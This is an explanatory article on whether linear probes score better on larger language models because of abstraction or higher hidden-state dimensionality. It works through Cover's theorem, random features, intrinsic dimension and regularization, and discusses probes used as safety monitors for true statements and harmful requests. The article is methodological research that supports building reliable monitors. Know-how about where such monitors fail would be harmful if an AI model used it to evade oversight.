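# Does rising probe accuracy in larger language models show abstraction or only higher dimensionality?

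## What a probe measures and why its accuracy can rise with model size

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network has learned. A researcher records the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, then trains a small separate classifier to predict some property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a sentence is true, or whether a request asks for help with a crime. If the classifier succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the internal numbers contain information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019 and warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

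Researchers who run the same probe on language models of one design but different sizes often find that it does better on the larger ones. Larger models may form more abstract concepts, but they also represent each word with more numbers, which lets the probe's classifier fit more labelings, including meaningless ones. The rise in accuracy is evidence of abstraction only to the extent that it remains after correcting for this effect.

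### Hidden states, width and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of computational blocks called layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The number of entries in this vector, or its number of dimensions, is the model's width.

A linear probe is a linear classifier (or, for a numerical label, a linear regression) that a researcher trains to predict a label from hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no label the usual choice is logistic regression:

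$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers where $d$ is the width, $w$ is a list of weights, one per dimension, and $b$ is an offset. The output $p(h)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". Training picks $w$ and $b$ so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe predicts "yes" wherever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, so its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the $d$-dimensional space in two. The labeling is linearly separable if some flat surface separates all the "yes" examples from all the "no" examples.

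*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" to study how models represent truth. The statement is true for Toronto and Canada and false for Chicago and Canada. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has width 3 and that its hidden state at the closing full stop is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) for the Toronto sentence and (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) for the Chicago one. A probe with weights (1, 0, −1) and offset −1 gives Toronto a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is true, and Chicago a score of −1, a probability of 0.27. The probe has found a direction along which these two sentences differ. The two scores don't show whether that direction represents truth or something that correlates with truth in sentences about cities.

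Linear probes of this kind go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted them to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 after the last block. The deeper layers held no more information about the image, but they represented it in a way that made the classes easier to separate linearly. Likewise, a better probe score on a larger model means that the label is easier to read off linearly, but the score alone does not show why.

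Training accuracy is the probe's accuracy on the examples used to set its weights, and held-out accuracy is its accuracy on other examples. The gap between them can be large, so only held-out accuracy is worth comparing across model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tests probes on true and false statements from a database of facts, in pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". One of the probes reads every layer at every token, which gives it 21,504 weights even on the smallest model tested, enough to fit 32 labels exactly. Yet when trained on 32 labels, it scored near chance on held-out statements for small and large models alike.

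The choice of held-out examples also matters. Wu and Wei held out whole relations, so if the probe was trained on statements about birthplaces, none appeared in its test. Memorizing particular people, or the typical phrasing of one kind of fact, would therefore help the probe little. A random split of the same statements would have been an easier test.

### Size and width rise together

Wu and Wei probed 20 models from five families and measured probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On true and false statements, with a million labels, the error of their all-layer probe fell from 0.18 on the smallest model in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). The error fell by about 14% with each doubling of the parameter count.

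The same family shows the difficulty. The last column in the table below gives the number of labels that a simpler probe, a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, needed to get halfway from chance error to the lowest error the model allows.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Layers | Labels to the half-way point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 127 |
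| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 15 |

Width grows ninefold while the parameter count grows almost 150-fold, and with one exception every step up in size also increases width. Fitting a curve to such points therefore cannot show which of the two accounts for the rise in accuracy. Wu and Wei in effect tried to separate them by predicting the error of a left-out model from either quantity, across their five families and six tasks. The typical miss in the logarithm of the error was 0.216 with parameters and 0.219 with width. On true and false statements alone, width did somewhat better, at 0.156 against 0.187.

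Published work sometimes treats abstraction and higher dimensionality as one thing. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that, within each model family it examined, increasing the parameter count "and thus the hidden dimensionality" consistently made scientific topics easier to separate. It attributes this to higher-dimensional spaces being better suited to complex meaning. That may be right, but the same result could occur because a larger space gives a classifier more dimensions in which to separate the topics.

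### What could make the curve rise

A concept is abstract, in a sense that experiments can check, when the model encodes it the same way across contexts, so that a probe trained in some contexts works in others. The test is cross-condition generalization, the probe's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, and passing it does not require that the model understand the concept. Marks and Tegmark claim that larger models have a "more abstract notion of truth". Their most telling plots show how LLaMA-2 models represent two sets of statements, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in both sets but in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one set should get the other backwards. In the 70B model, both sets separated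 along a common direction. On this account, probe accuracy rises with model size because the representation of truth changes in kind.

Higher dimensionality alone could also explain rising accuracy, even if the model hasn't learned the concept. Each extra dimension gives the probe another weight, and with more dimensions, a flat surface can reproduce a larger share of arbitrary labelings. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the known problems with probing, since earlier work had shown that linear probes can score high on tasks with random labels. Alain and Bengio worried about it from the start and recommended reducing the number of features before fitting. Extra dimensions can also help on held-out data, because even random mixtures of an input may separate its categories. In that case, the gain comes from the network's architecture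 rather than from anything it learned.

Probe accuracy may also rise because larger models store more facts. A truth probe has no stored fact to draw on for a statement about Bruce Darnell's military service if the model never learned about it. Wu and Wei sampled subjects across all levels of fame, which kept famous names from dominating and made missing knowledge more likely to affect the results. Two models could encode truth in exactly the same way and differ only in how many of the relevant facts they have stored. Another dataset gives weak evidence that stored facts aren't the whole explanation. For a task on agreement with false claims, Wu and Wei kept only facts that the instruction-tuned 0.5B model had judged correctly, and probe error still fell by about a quarter with each doubling of model size. The evidence is weak because the 0.5B model could have judged some facts correctly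 by luck when answering yes or no, and because the task puts each fact in a conversation that larger models may simply process better.

A probe can also rely on surface cues, which are features of the text that reveal the label without the concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of a model. Differences in format between the three types of problem entirely explained the separation. Such cues are common. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur in a text on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. Their own truth statements also contain surface cues. One test relation concerns given names, and spelling alone helps a lot when the choice for Genichi Kawakami is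 between "Gen'ichi" and "Angelo". If a larger model represents spelling or layout in more detail, its probe score will rise on such data.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations agree about the headline curve and part ways when an experimenter changes something else.

| Change to the experiment | More abstract concept | Extra dimensions | More stored facts | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
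| Random labels in place of real ones | No rise with size | Rise | No rise | Little rise |
| Random weights in place of trained ones | No rise | Rise | No rise | Possible rise, where the words alone give the label away |
| Same number of dimensions from every model | Rise remains | Rise disappears | Rise remains | Rise remains |
| Successive training checkpoints of one model | Accuracy climbs | Accuracy stays flat | Accuracy climbs | Accuracy climbs early |
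| Test contexts absent from probe training | Rise remains | Little or no rise | Rise where only the larger model has the facts | Accuracy drops where the cue breaks |

Training can raise probe accuracy without adding width. Checkpoints, the snapshots a developer saves during training, all have the same width. Wu and Wei probed checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, and the error on true and false statements fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy also rose steadily across checkpoints of another open model, Pythia-6.9B. Further training after the main phase helps too. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 have the same widths as the originals, and with 100,000 labels their probe error was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the originals, depending on size. These results do not show how much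 of the difference between model sizes comes from learning.

The exception in the Qwen2.5 table comes closer to that, because the 14B and 32B models share a width of 5,120. When Wu and Wei fitted their size law to each pair of neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes, the last-token probe's error fell in all six pairs. Even the shallowest of the six slopes would mean a drop in error of about a tenth between 14B and 32B. But the number of labels needed to reach the half-way point barely changed between those two models (65 and 63), after falling at every earlier step that added width. One pair of models is weak evidence, and these results are compatible with effects of both size and width.

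The number of labels a probe needed fell across the whole model family, and the 72B model needed about a hundredth as many as the 0.5B model. Dimensions that carry nothing useful should increase the number of labels a probe needs, since each adds a weight to estimate. The larger models therefore added more than useless dimensions, but what they added could have been more facts or sharper cues rather than abstraction.

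Stored facts and abstraction are the hardest to tell apart, since they differ only in the table's last row. Separating them requires statements whose truth value every model in the comparison already stores, tested in contexts where the likely cues no longer match truth, such as negation. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and at −0.63 when the sentences contained "not". A probe that detected plausibility instead of truth would score very well on the plain sentences and worse than chance on the negated ones.

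### Why the cause matters for predicting larger models

Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smaller models of a family and predicted the probe error of the next size up before training any probe on it. With the most labels available, 72% of the predictions came within 0.02 of the measured value. A safety team can use such a forecast to estimate how accurate its monitor will be without knowing why error falls with model size, as long as the new model belongs to the same family and the texts resemble the old ones.

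Predicting what a larger model will *represent*, however, depends on why accuracy rises. If extra dimensions cause the rise, the accuracy of small models is no evidence about the concepts of large ones. If stored facts cause it, a probe on the larger model will cover more cases but fail in the same sorts of context as before. If abstraction causes it, accuracy may rise smoothly while the representation changes abruptly. In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe on either set of number comparisons could do well, but its score would not reveal that the two directions were opposed or that they would align in the 70B model. Studying the smaller model's "truth direction" would therefore have misled a researcher about the larger model.

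A careful comparison therefore starts with the explanations that require the least learning. The experimenter first calculates how added width affects a classifier even when the labels are noise, then measures the rise in accuracy on held-out data, with enough labels for every model. Control tasks, which train the probe on random labels, show how much of its score could come from memorizing. Probing networks with random weights shows how much accuracy the architecture gives without training, and giving every probe the same number of dimensions controls for width. The rise is worth testing for abstraction only if it remains after these checks. That test uses contexts absent from the probe's training data and facts that the smallest model already encodes.

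## What a wider hidden state does without any learning

A linear probe with enough dimensions can reproduce every label in a set of hidden states, even when the labels were assigned by coin flip. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that a family of surfaces with $d$ adjustable parameters can separate about $2d$ randomly labeled points. This result is called Cover's theorem, though the counting argument behind it is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, traced the proof through several authors to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

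### Counting the labelings a flat surface can reproduce

Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labelings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a flat surface through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The derivation in Orhan's (2014) *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* adds one point at a time.

Start with a separable labeling of $N$ points and add a new point. The separating surface puts the new point on one side or the other, so the labeling extends to the larger set in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating surface passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then moves that point to either side. The question becomes how many labelings have such a surface. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which amounts to separating the old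 points in a space with one dimension fewer, so the number is $C(N,d-1)$. Hence

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

A single point has two labelings, both separable in one or more dimensions. The recursion works like Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Four points in a plane have 16 labelings, and by the formula a line through the origin can separate $2(1+3) = 8$ of them. Most probes also have an offset, so the line need not pass through the origin. Adding an offset is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to every hidden state, so it counts as one extra dimension. With it, a line can separate $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labelings. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labelings it cannot separate are those that put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

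Dividing the formula by the $2^N$ possible labelings gives the share that are separable. This share equals the probability that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d-1$ heads. When $N = 2d$, the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $2d-1$ tosses is exactly one half, by symmetry.

For large $N$, the number of heads approximately follows a bell curve. With 2,000 examples and a probe with an offset, there are 1,999 tosses, so the expected number of heads is 999.5, with a standard deviation of 22.4. At width 896, the share of labelings the probe can separate equals the probability of getting at most 896 heads, which is 4.6 standard deviations below the mean.

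| Width | Share of random labelings of 2,000 examples that a probe can separate |
|---|---|
| 896 | about 2 in a million |
| 950 | 1.4% |
| 999 | 50% |
| 1,050 | 98.9% |
| 1,536 | 100%, to more than 100 decimal places |

The first and last widths belong to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. If a probe fits 2,000 labels perfectly on the 0.5B model, the labels almost certainly have some structure. On the 1.5B model, a perfect fit is nearly certain whatever the labels are, so it is not evidence of structure. The probability of fitting random labels perfectly rises from near zero to near one over only about a hundred dimensions, so a modest increase in model size can make a perfect fit uninformative.

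A probe that predicts numbers has to match exact values, so it needs one dimension per label, whereas a classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of a surface and needs one for every two labels. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the training error of a least-squares probe that reads $m$ dimensions and has $n$ labels. The error is proportional to $1 - m/n$ until $m$ reaches $n$, and zero from there on. With 2,000 labels of pure noise and a width of 896, the training error is only 55% of the noise variance. The probe appears to explain the other 45% only because of its number of weights.

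### Random labels stay at chance on new examples

None of this carries over to held-out accuracy. If a coin flip decides each label, the label of a new example is independent of everything in the training set, so the probe will be right half the time at any width. It can do better than chance only if the same unit, such as a word with a fixed random label, occurs in both the training and test sets, as it does in control tasks.

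Cover called a new point ambiguous if two surfaces that both fit the training labels would place it in different classes. For a randomly chosen separable labeling of $N$ examples and a probe on $d$ dimensions with an offset, the probability of ambiguity is $C(N,d)/C(N,d+1)$. With 2,000 examples at width 896, this is about 80%. The probability stays close to 100% until there are two examples per dimension, then falls slowly, roughly as $1/(N/d-1)$, to about 5% at twenty examples per dimension.

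Cover deliberately left out the tendency of real categories to cluster. Probes with fewer examples than dimensions often work because the "yes" examples lie near each other, and any sensible training method places the boundary between the clusters. Held-out accuracy that is really above chance therefore always reflects some regularity that links the hidden states to the labels. Cover's theorem doesn't identify the source of that regularity, but it does rule out the simplest version of the width explanation, in which a wider model scores better on new examples merely because its probe can fit more labelings.

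### What empty dimensions cost

Suppose now that the labels are real, that a few dimensions carry the concept, and that a larger model adds only dimensions unrelated to it. The difference-of-means probe is simple enough to analyze by hand. It averages the hidden states of the "yes" and "no" examples separately, uses the difference between the two averages as its weights, and puts the boundary halfway between them.

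Suppose the true means of two classes are a distance $s$ apart, and the hidden states in each class scatter around their mean independently in every dimension, with variance 1. With $n$ examples, half from each class, the average of each class has an error variance of $2/n$ per dimension, and the difference between the two averages has an error variance of $4/n$. These errors add up over $d$ dimensions, so the squared length of the estimated difference is about $s^2 + 4d/n$ instead of $s^2$.

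The extra length points in useless directions. A new example's score picks up random variation in proportion to the full length of the weights, while the class means differ only along the true direction. Dividing the distance from a class mean to the boundary by the spread of the scores gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sqrt{s^2 + 4d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The position of the boundary also has an error, but it is tiny at these sample sizes. With unlimited examples the formula becomes $\Phi(s/2)$, the best any probe could do on these data.

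When the separation is $s = 3$, probe accuracy has a ceiling of 93.3%. At width 896 with 1,000 examples, $4d/n$ is 3.58 and the argument of $\Phi$ is $9/(2 \times 3.55) = 1.27$, which gives an accuracy of 89.8%. Increasing the width to 8,192 with the same number of examples raises $4d/n$ to 32.8, which lowers the argument to $9/(2 \times 6.46) = 0.70$ and the accuracy to 75.7%.

| Width | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
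|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| 1,536 | 87.6% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| 3,584 | 82.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| 8,192 | 75.7% | 90.0% | 93.0% |

Statisticians met this problem in tumor classification, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a bound on the error of such classifiers. The bound reduces to the formula above when the classes are balanced and the noise is equal and independent in every dimension. They showed that unless the squared separation grows at least in proportion to the square root of $d/n$, the classifier can do as badly as guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable in principle.

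Empty dimensions therefore lower probe accuracy as models get wider. With 1,000 examples, the class separation would have to rise from 3 to about 4.25 between widths 896 and 8,192 to keep accuracy at 90%. With a small, fixed number of labels, accuracy can stay flat even when the hidden states really improve. With 100,000 labels, the loss of accuracy from empty dimensions almost disappears. Differences in label count explain why comparisons of the same models can disagree, so any measurement on real models needs to account for them.

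The formula assumes a simple probe. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on its weights, can behave in the opposite way. In the model of Njaradi and colleagues, the part of its held-out error that comes from noisy labels is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$, the ratio of dimensions to labels, is below 1, and to $1/(\gamma-1)$ when it is above 1. Both expressions grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With 2,000 labels, the factor is 0.8 at width 896, 3.3 at width 1,536 and 42 at width 2,048, after which it falls to 1.3 at width 3,584 and 0.3 at width 8,192. A researcher who probed only the three largest widths would see this part of the held-out error shrink as the models grew, even if the models had learned nothing more about the concept. The wider probe also recovers less of the true signal from the same number of labels, so its total error need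 not be lower than that of the narrowest.

If each added dimension carried as much independent evidence about the label as the old ones, $s^2$ would grow in proportion to width, and accuracy in the example would rise from 89.8% at width 896 to above 99.9% at width 8,192. Copying the old dimensions would not achieve this, because a linear copy repeats the irrelevant variation along with the signal. The new dimensions have to contain information that a linear probe could not get from the old ones, which they can do without any learning if they are nonlinear.

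### Random features make new functions readable

Truth under negation is a convenient example. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if the core claim of a sentence is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ if the sentence contains "not" and $-1$ if it does not. The whole sentence is true exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. This function is called exclusive or (XOR), and it is one of the two labelings of a square's corners that no line can reproduce. For any weights $w_1, w_2$ and offset $b$, the scores $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ at $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to $2b$, and so do the scores at $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$. Since the two sums are equal, the scores in one pair cannot both be negative while those in the other are both positive.

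The two numbers next go through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many neural networks use. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so its output is $\max(0, a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$. Suppose a random draw gives unit A the weights $(1.0, 0.6)$ and unit B the weights $(-0.7, -0.9)$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sentence true? | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
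| +1 | +1 | no | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe with weights $-1$ and $-1$ and offset 1.1 classifies all four cases correctly. The two units are untrained and neither represents the truth of the sentence, but together they map the four cases to points that a linear boundary can separate.

Some random draws of the weights fail. If a unit's weight on $x_2$ is positive and larger in magnitude than its weight on $x_1$, the unit outputs zero whenever $x_2 = -1$. If every unit is like this, the inputs $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ produce the same hidden state and no probe can tell them apart. A unit with weights from a symmetric random distribution is equally likely to fall into any of four such groups, defined by which input has the larger weight and the sign of that weight. Three or more units are enough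 unless they all fall into one group. For $m$ units, the probability of this is $4 \times (1/4)^m$, which is 1 in 16 for three units and about 4 in a million for ten.

The probe on these random units also classifies new examples correctly if the inputs vary only a little around the four corners, because the units' outputs then vary only a little too. Wider random layers reliably make more functions of the input linearly readable on held-out data, which makes width a serious explanation for rising probe accuracy. Cover gave the general form of this argument in 1964. He transformed each pattern with a set of measurement functions before applying the linear classifier, and showed that his count then applies unchanged, with $d$ now the number of functions. A flat surface in the new space can correspond to a sphere or a more complicated curved surface in the old one.

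A random layer can only recombine information that reaches it. It can compute the truth of a statement that may be negated from the truth of the core claim and the presence of "not", but it cannot supply the fact that Toronto is in Canada. If the labels in an experiment depend on shallow properties of the text, a probe on random features will therefore predict them well, and the rise in accuracy with size will look like a concept forming.

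A probe on $d$ dimensions is also limited to combining at most $d$ independent functions of the input, plus a constant. A polynomial of degree $r$ in $m$ inputs has $\binom{m+r}{r}$ coefficients. With 896 independent inputs and $r = 2$, that is 402,753 coefficients, and a width of 8,192 is only about 2% of that number. A random layer of that width would therefore make any particular interaction between inputs only weakly readable.

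The opposite holds when there are few independent inputs. If the input varies along only 20 directions, there are 231 functions with products of up to two inputs, 1,771 with up to three and 10,626 with up to four. A width of 896 has room for all the functions with products of up to two inputs, and a width of 2,048 has room for those with up to three, but even a width of 8,192 is too small for those with up to four. A random layer may not use this room well, but the counts show why a wider network could gain access to more complicated functions, one degree at a time, without learning them. How much this matters in a language model depends on how many directions its hidden states vary along.

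### Counting the dimensions that hidden states occupy

Each point on a coiled wire has three spatial coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The intrinsic dimension of hidden states is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how they vary locally. These quantities need not correspond to straight lines.

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension $I$ from distances between neighbors. A common method, TwoNN, finds each hidden state's two nearest neighbors and divides the larger distance by the smaller. The second neighbor is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions but only 3.5% farther in 20, because points in high-dimensional spaces have many neighbors at almost the same distance. If the data are spread about evenly at that small scale, the share of points whose ratio is below $\mu$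 is $1 - \mu^{-I}$. Researchers fit this curve to the measured ratios to estimate $I$. Noise dominates at very short distances, so an improved method, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbors, such as the 32nd and the 64th, and researchers look for a range of distances over which the estimate stays stable.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five open language models with a width of 4,096. They took the hidden state of the last token in 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus. In every model, the intrinsic dimension was in the tens, about a hundredth of the width. In most models, it peaked in the early middle layers, from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32.

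To see whether model size matters, they measured three models from Pythia, a family of language models trained in many sizes on the same text.

| Pythia model | Width | Increase in width over the previous model | Peak intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 2,560 | | lowest of the three |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 60% | much higher than at 2.8B |
| 12B | 5,120 | 25% | slightly higher than at 6.9B |

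The peak grew with model size, but less than in proportion to width. This is based on only three data points from one model family, but other measurements point the same way and show even less growth. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 for all six of its models, whose widths run from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values mostly between 5 and 38 for models 768 to 4,096 wide, regardless of size. The estimates depend on the method, the text and whether researchers use the peak or the average over layers, so small disagreements about growth are to be expected.

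Learning affects the intrinsic dimension even at constant width. Cheng and colleagues followed the 6.9B Pythia model across training checkpoints and saw the intrinsic dimension increase and the peak sharpen. Untrained models had no peak, and shuffling the input words lowered it in trained ones. Higher intrinsic dimension is therefore partly a product of learning, which makes abstraction and dimensionality harder to separate as explanations. A rise with model size could mean that the larger model represents more independent properties of the text.

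The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on each layer. Around the peak, scores dropped for sentence length and word identity but were highest for tasks such as spotting two swapped words or an implausible noun. The researchers describe this as abstract linguistic processing, by which they mean syntax and semantics rather than surface form. That is a weaker claim than cross-condition generalization, since a probe can detect a swapped word pair without using the same direction in every context.

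A wide hidden state with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can give a linear probe more freedom than 20 dimensions would, because the probe depends on the number of straight directions the hidden states fill, their linear dimension. For example, let a single number $t$ determine the hidden state $(t, t^2, t^3, \dots, t^d)$. The intrinsic dimension is 1 for any $d$, but a linear probe on these coordinates is a polynomial of degree $d$ in $t$, which can reproduce any labels on $d+1$ distinct points. Cover's count therefore applies in full to points on this curve, as it would to points scattered through the whole space.

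Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured linear and intrinsic dimension in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used principal component analysis to count the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, which gives the linear dimension. On ordinary text, every additional 1,000 dimensions of width came with about 810 more linear dimensions but only 1.7 more intrinsic dimensions. On artificial sentences, the same increase in width came with 360 to 460 more linear dimensions and no significant increase in intrinsic dimension. One model of 160 million parameters was an exception on shuffled text. Its middle layers had fewer than 50 linear dimensions because a few dimensions with very large values accounted for nearly all the variance.

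The wider models' extra linear dimensions are therefore in use, so a linear probe has almost as many dimensions to work with as the width suggests. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, the intrinsic dimension collapsed while the linear dimension rose. Across datasets, the linear dimension also closely tracked how poorly a file-compression program could shrink the text, a measure of surface variety. The extra dimensions seem to carry details of wording more than concepts, which helps a probe on new examples whenever wording correlates with the label.

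We would also expect few intrinsic dimensions and many linear ones if the layers acted like the random units in the XOR example, mapping a few quantities nonlinearly to many coordinates. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since training could produce the same geometry by arranging the coordinates in a useful way. Probing networks with random weights is a more direct test.

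### How regularization changes the count

In Cover's theorem, a direction in which hidden states differ by a thousandth of a unit counts as much as one in which they differ by ten, because the weights can be as large as necessary to amplify the difference. Regularization, the usual penalty on large weights, discourages a probe from relying on the weak directions.

For ridge regression, a least-squares probe that adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to its training error, the effective number of dimensions has a simple formula. If the hidden states have variance $v_j$ along the $j$th principal direction and there are $n$ examples,

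$$d_{\text{eff}} \approx \sum_j \frac{n v_j}{n v_j + \lambda}.$$

A direction counts as almost a full dimension when $nv_j$ is far above $\lambda$, and as almost none when $nv_j$ is far below it. A similar formula applies to logistic regression, but it weights each example by the uncertainty of the probe's prediction.

For example, a hidden state of width 1,000 might have 50 strong directions of variance 1 and 950 weak ones of variance 0.001. A probe trained on 10,000 examples without a penalty can use all 1,000 dimensions, and doubling the width by adding more weak directions gives it 2,000. With a penalty of $\lambda = 100$, the effective number of dimensions is about 136 at the original width and 227 at the doubled width. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, it is about 55 and 65, so doubling the width barely changes what the probe can fit. A probe with this larger penalty can no longer match most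 random labelings, because doing so would take large weights in the weak directions, which the penalty discourages.

A harsher alternative is to discard the weak directions altogether. In the theory of Njaradi and colleagues, the probe uses only the leading principal components, which are estimated from a separate unlabeled sample. The smallest representation works best when unlabeled data are abundant and labels are scarce, but a larger one generalizes better when unlabeled data are scarce. They saw similar behavior when they trained linear probes on pretrained language models. The best number of dimensions for a probe therefore depends partly on the number of labels, and comparing two models at their full widths can favor either one.

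Regularization helps less when useful and useless directions have the same variance. Fan and Fan note that ridge regression approaches a separate regression on each feature as its penalty goes to infinity. In the equal-variance example above, that limit is the difference-of-means probe, whose accuracy fell from 89.8% at the narrowest hidden state to 75.7% at the widest. A penalty protects a probe from useless dimensions only to the extent that the concept lies along directions where the hidden states vary more than elsewhere. Larger models may well satisfy this condition for only some concepts.

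The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the hidden states, which differs between models. If a second model had the same 1,000 directions as in the example but its hidden-state values were twice as large, every variance would be four times as large, and $\lambda = 1{,}000$ would act as $\lambda = 250$ does on the first model. The effective number of dimensions would rise from 55 to about 85, with the same width and information. Using one penalty for every model size therefore does not give the probes equal capacity, and part of a rise in accuracy with size could come from larger hidden-state values.

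## How to measure probe accuracy across model sizes

A rise in probe accuracy with model size is evidence about the models only if every probe was trained on the same examples and fitted equally carefully. Unequal regularization penalties violate this condition, as does a split that puts near-copies of test examples in the training set. Choosing the layer on the test data favors models with more layers, and having too few labels can lower probe accuracy on the widest models. Even without these problems, accuracy can rise with size because the wording of the examples gives the label away. Wu and Wei varied model size, model family, task, number of labels and type of probe together, which they say no earlier probe study had done. Their experiment is a good guide to the procedure, although it lacks two of the checks needed to answer this question.

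### One dataset and one split for every model

Every model should get the same texts and the same training and test split, with related examples kept on the same side. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) probed four language models for what a user's request demands: outside information, further processing such as arithmetic, or an action that changes something. Part of its data consists of families of eight requests about one situation, with one request for each combination of demands. The study kept each family whole when splitting the data. Because each family contains every label once, recognizing the situation doesn't help a probe predict the label. The study also reserved five of the 25 subject areas in this part of the data for testing.

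Wu and Wei held out whole relations for true and false statements, but for harmful requests they split only by pair. Each pair is a harmful request and a harmless counterpart, and most of the 522,671 pairs come from 183,660 distinct requests in public collections. Two pairs written from the same original request can therefore end up on opposite sides of the split. The measured error on that task may be a little too low as a result, and if larger models represent paraphrases more alike, the overlap would lower their error more. Splitting by original request would have avoided this overlap.

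### Tuning the penalty and choosing the layer

Hidden states differ in scale between models, so researchers usually standardize them by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples. Even then, a single regularization penalty is not fair across widths, because wider models have more dimensions with the same variance. Wu and Wei therefore tried eight penalties, from 0.0001 to 1,000, for every model. Choo and colleagues used one fixed penalty, which does little harm among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters but could distort a comparison of models from 0.5 to 72 billion.

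Larger models also have more layers, so reporting the best layer's test accuracy gives them a larger upward bias. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer of every model and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of 24 layers would score 76.3% on average and the best of 80 layers 77.9%, a gap of 1.6 points between equally accurate probes. Neighboring layers hold similar information, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it always favors the deeper model. With 36,000 test examples, the size of each of Wu and Wei's test sets, the gap would shrink to about 0.1 points.

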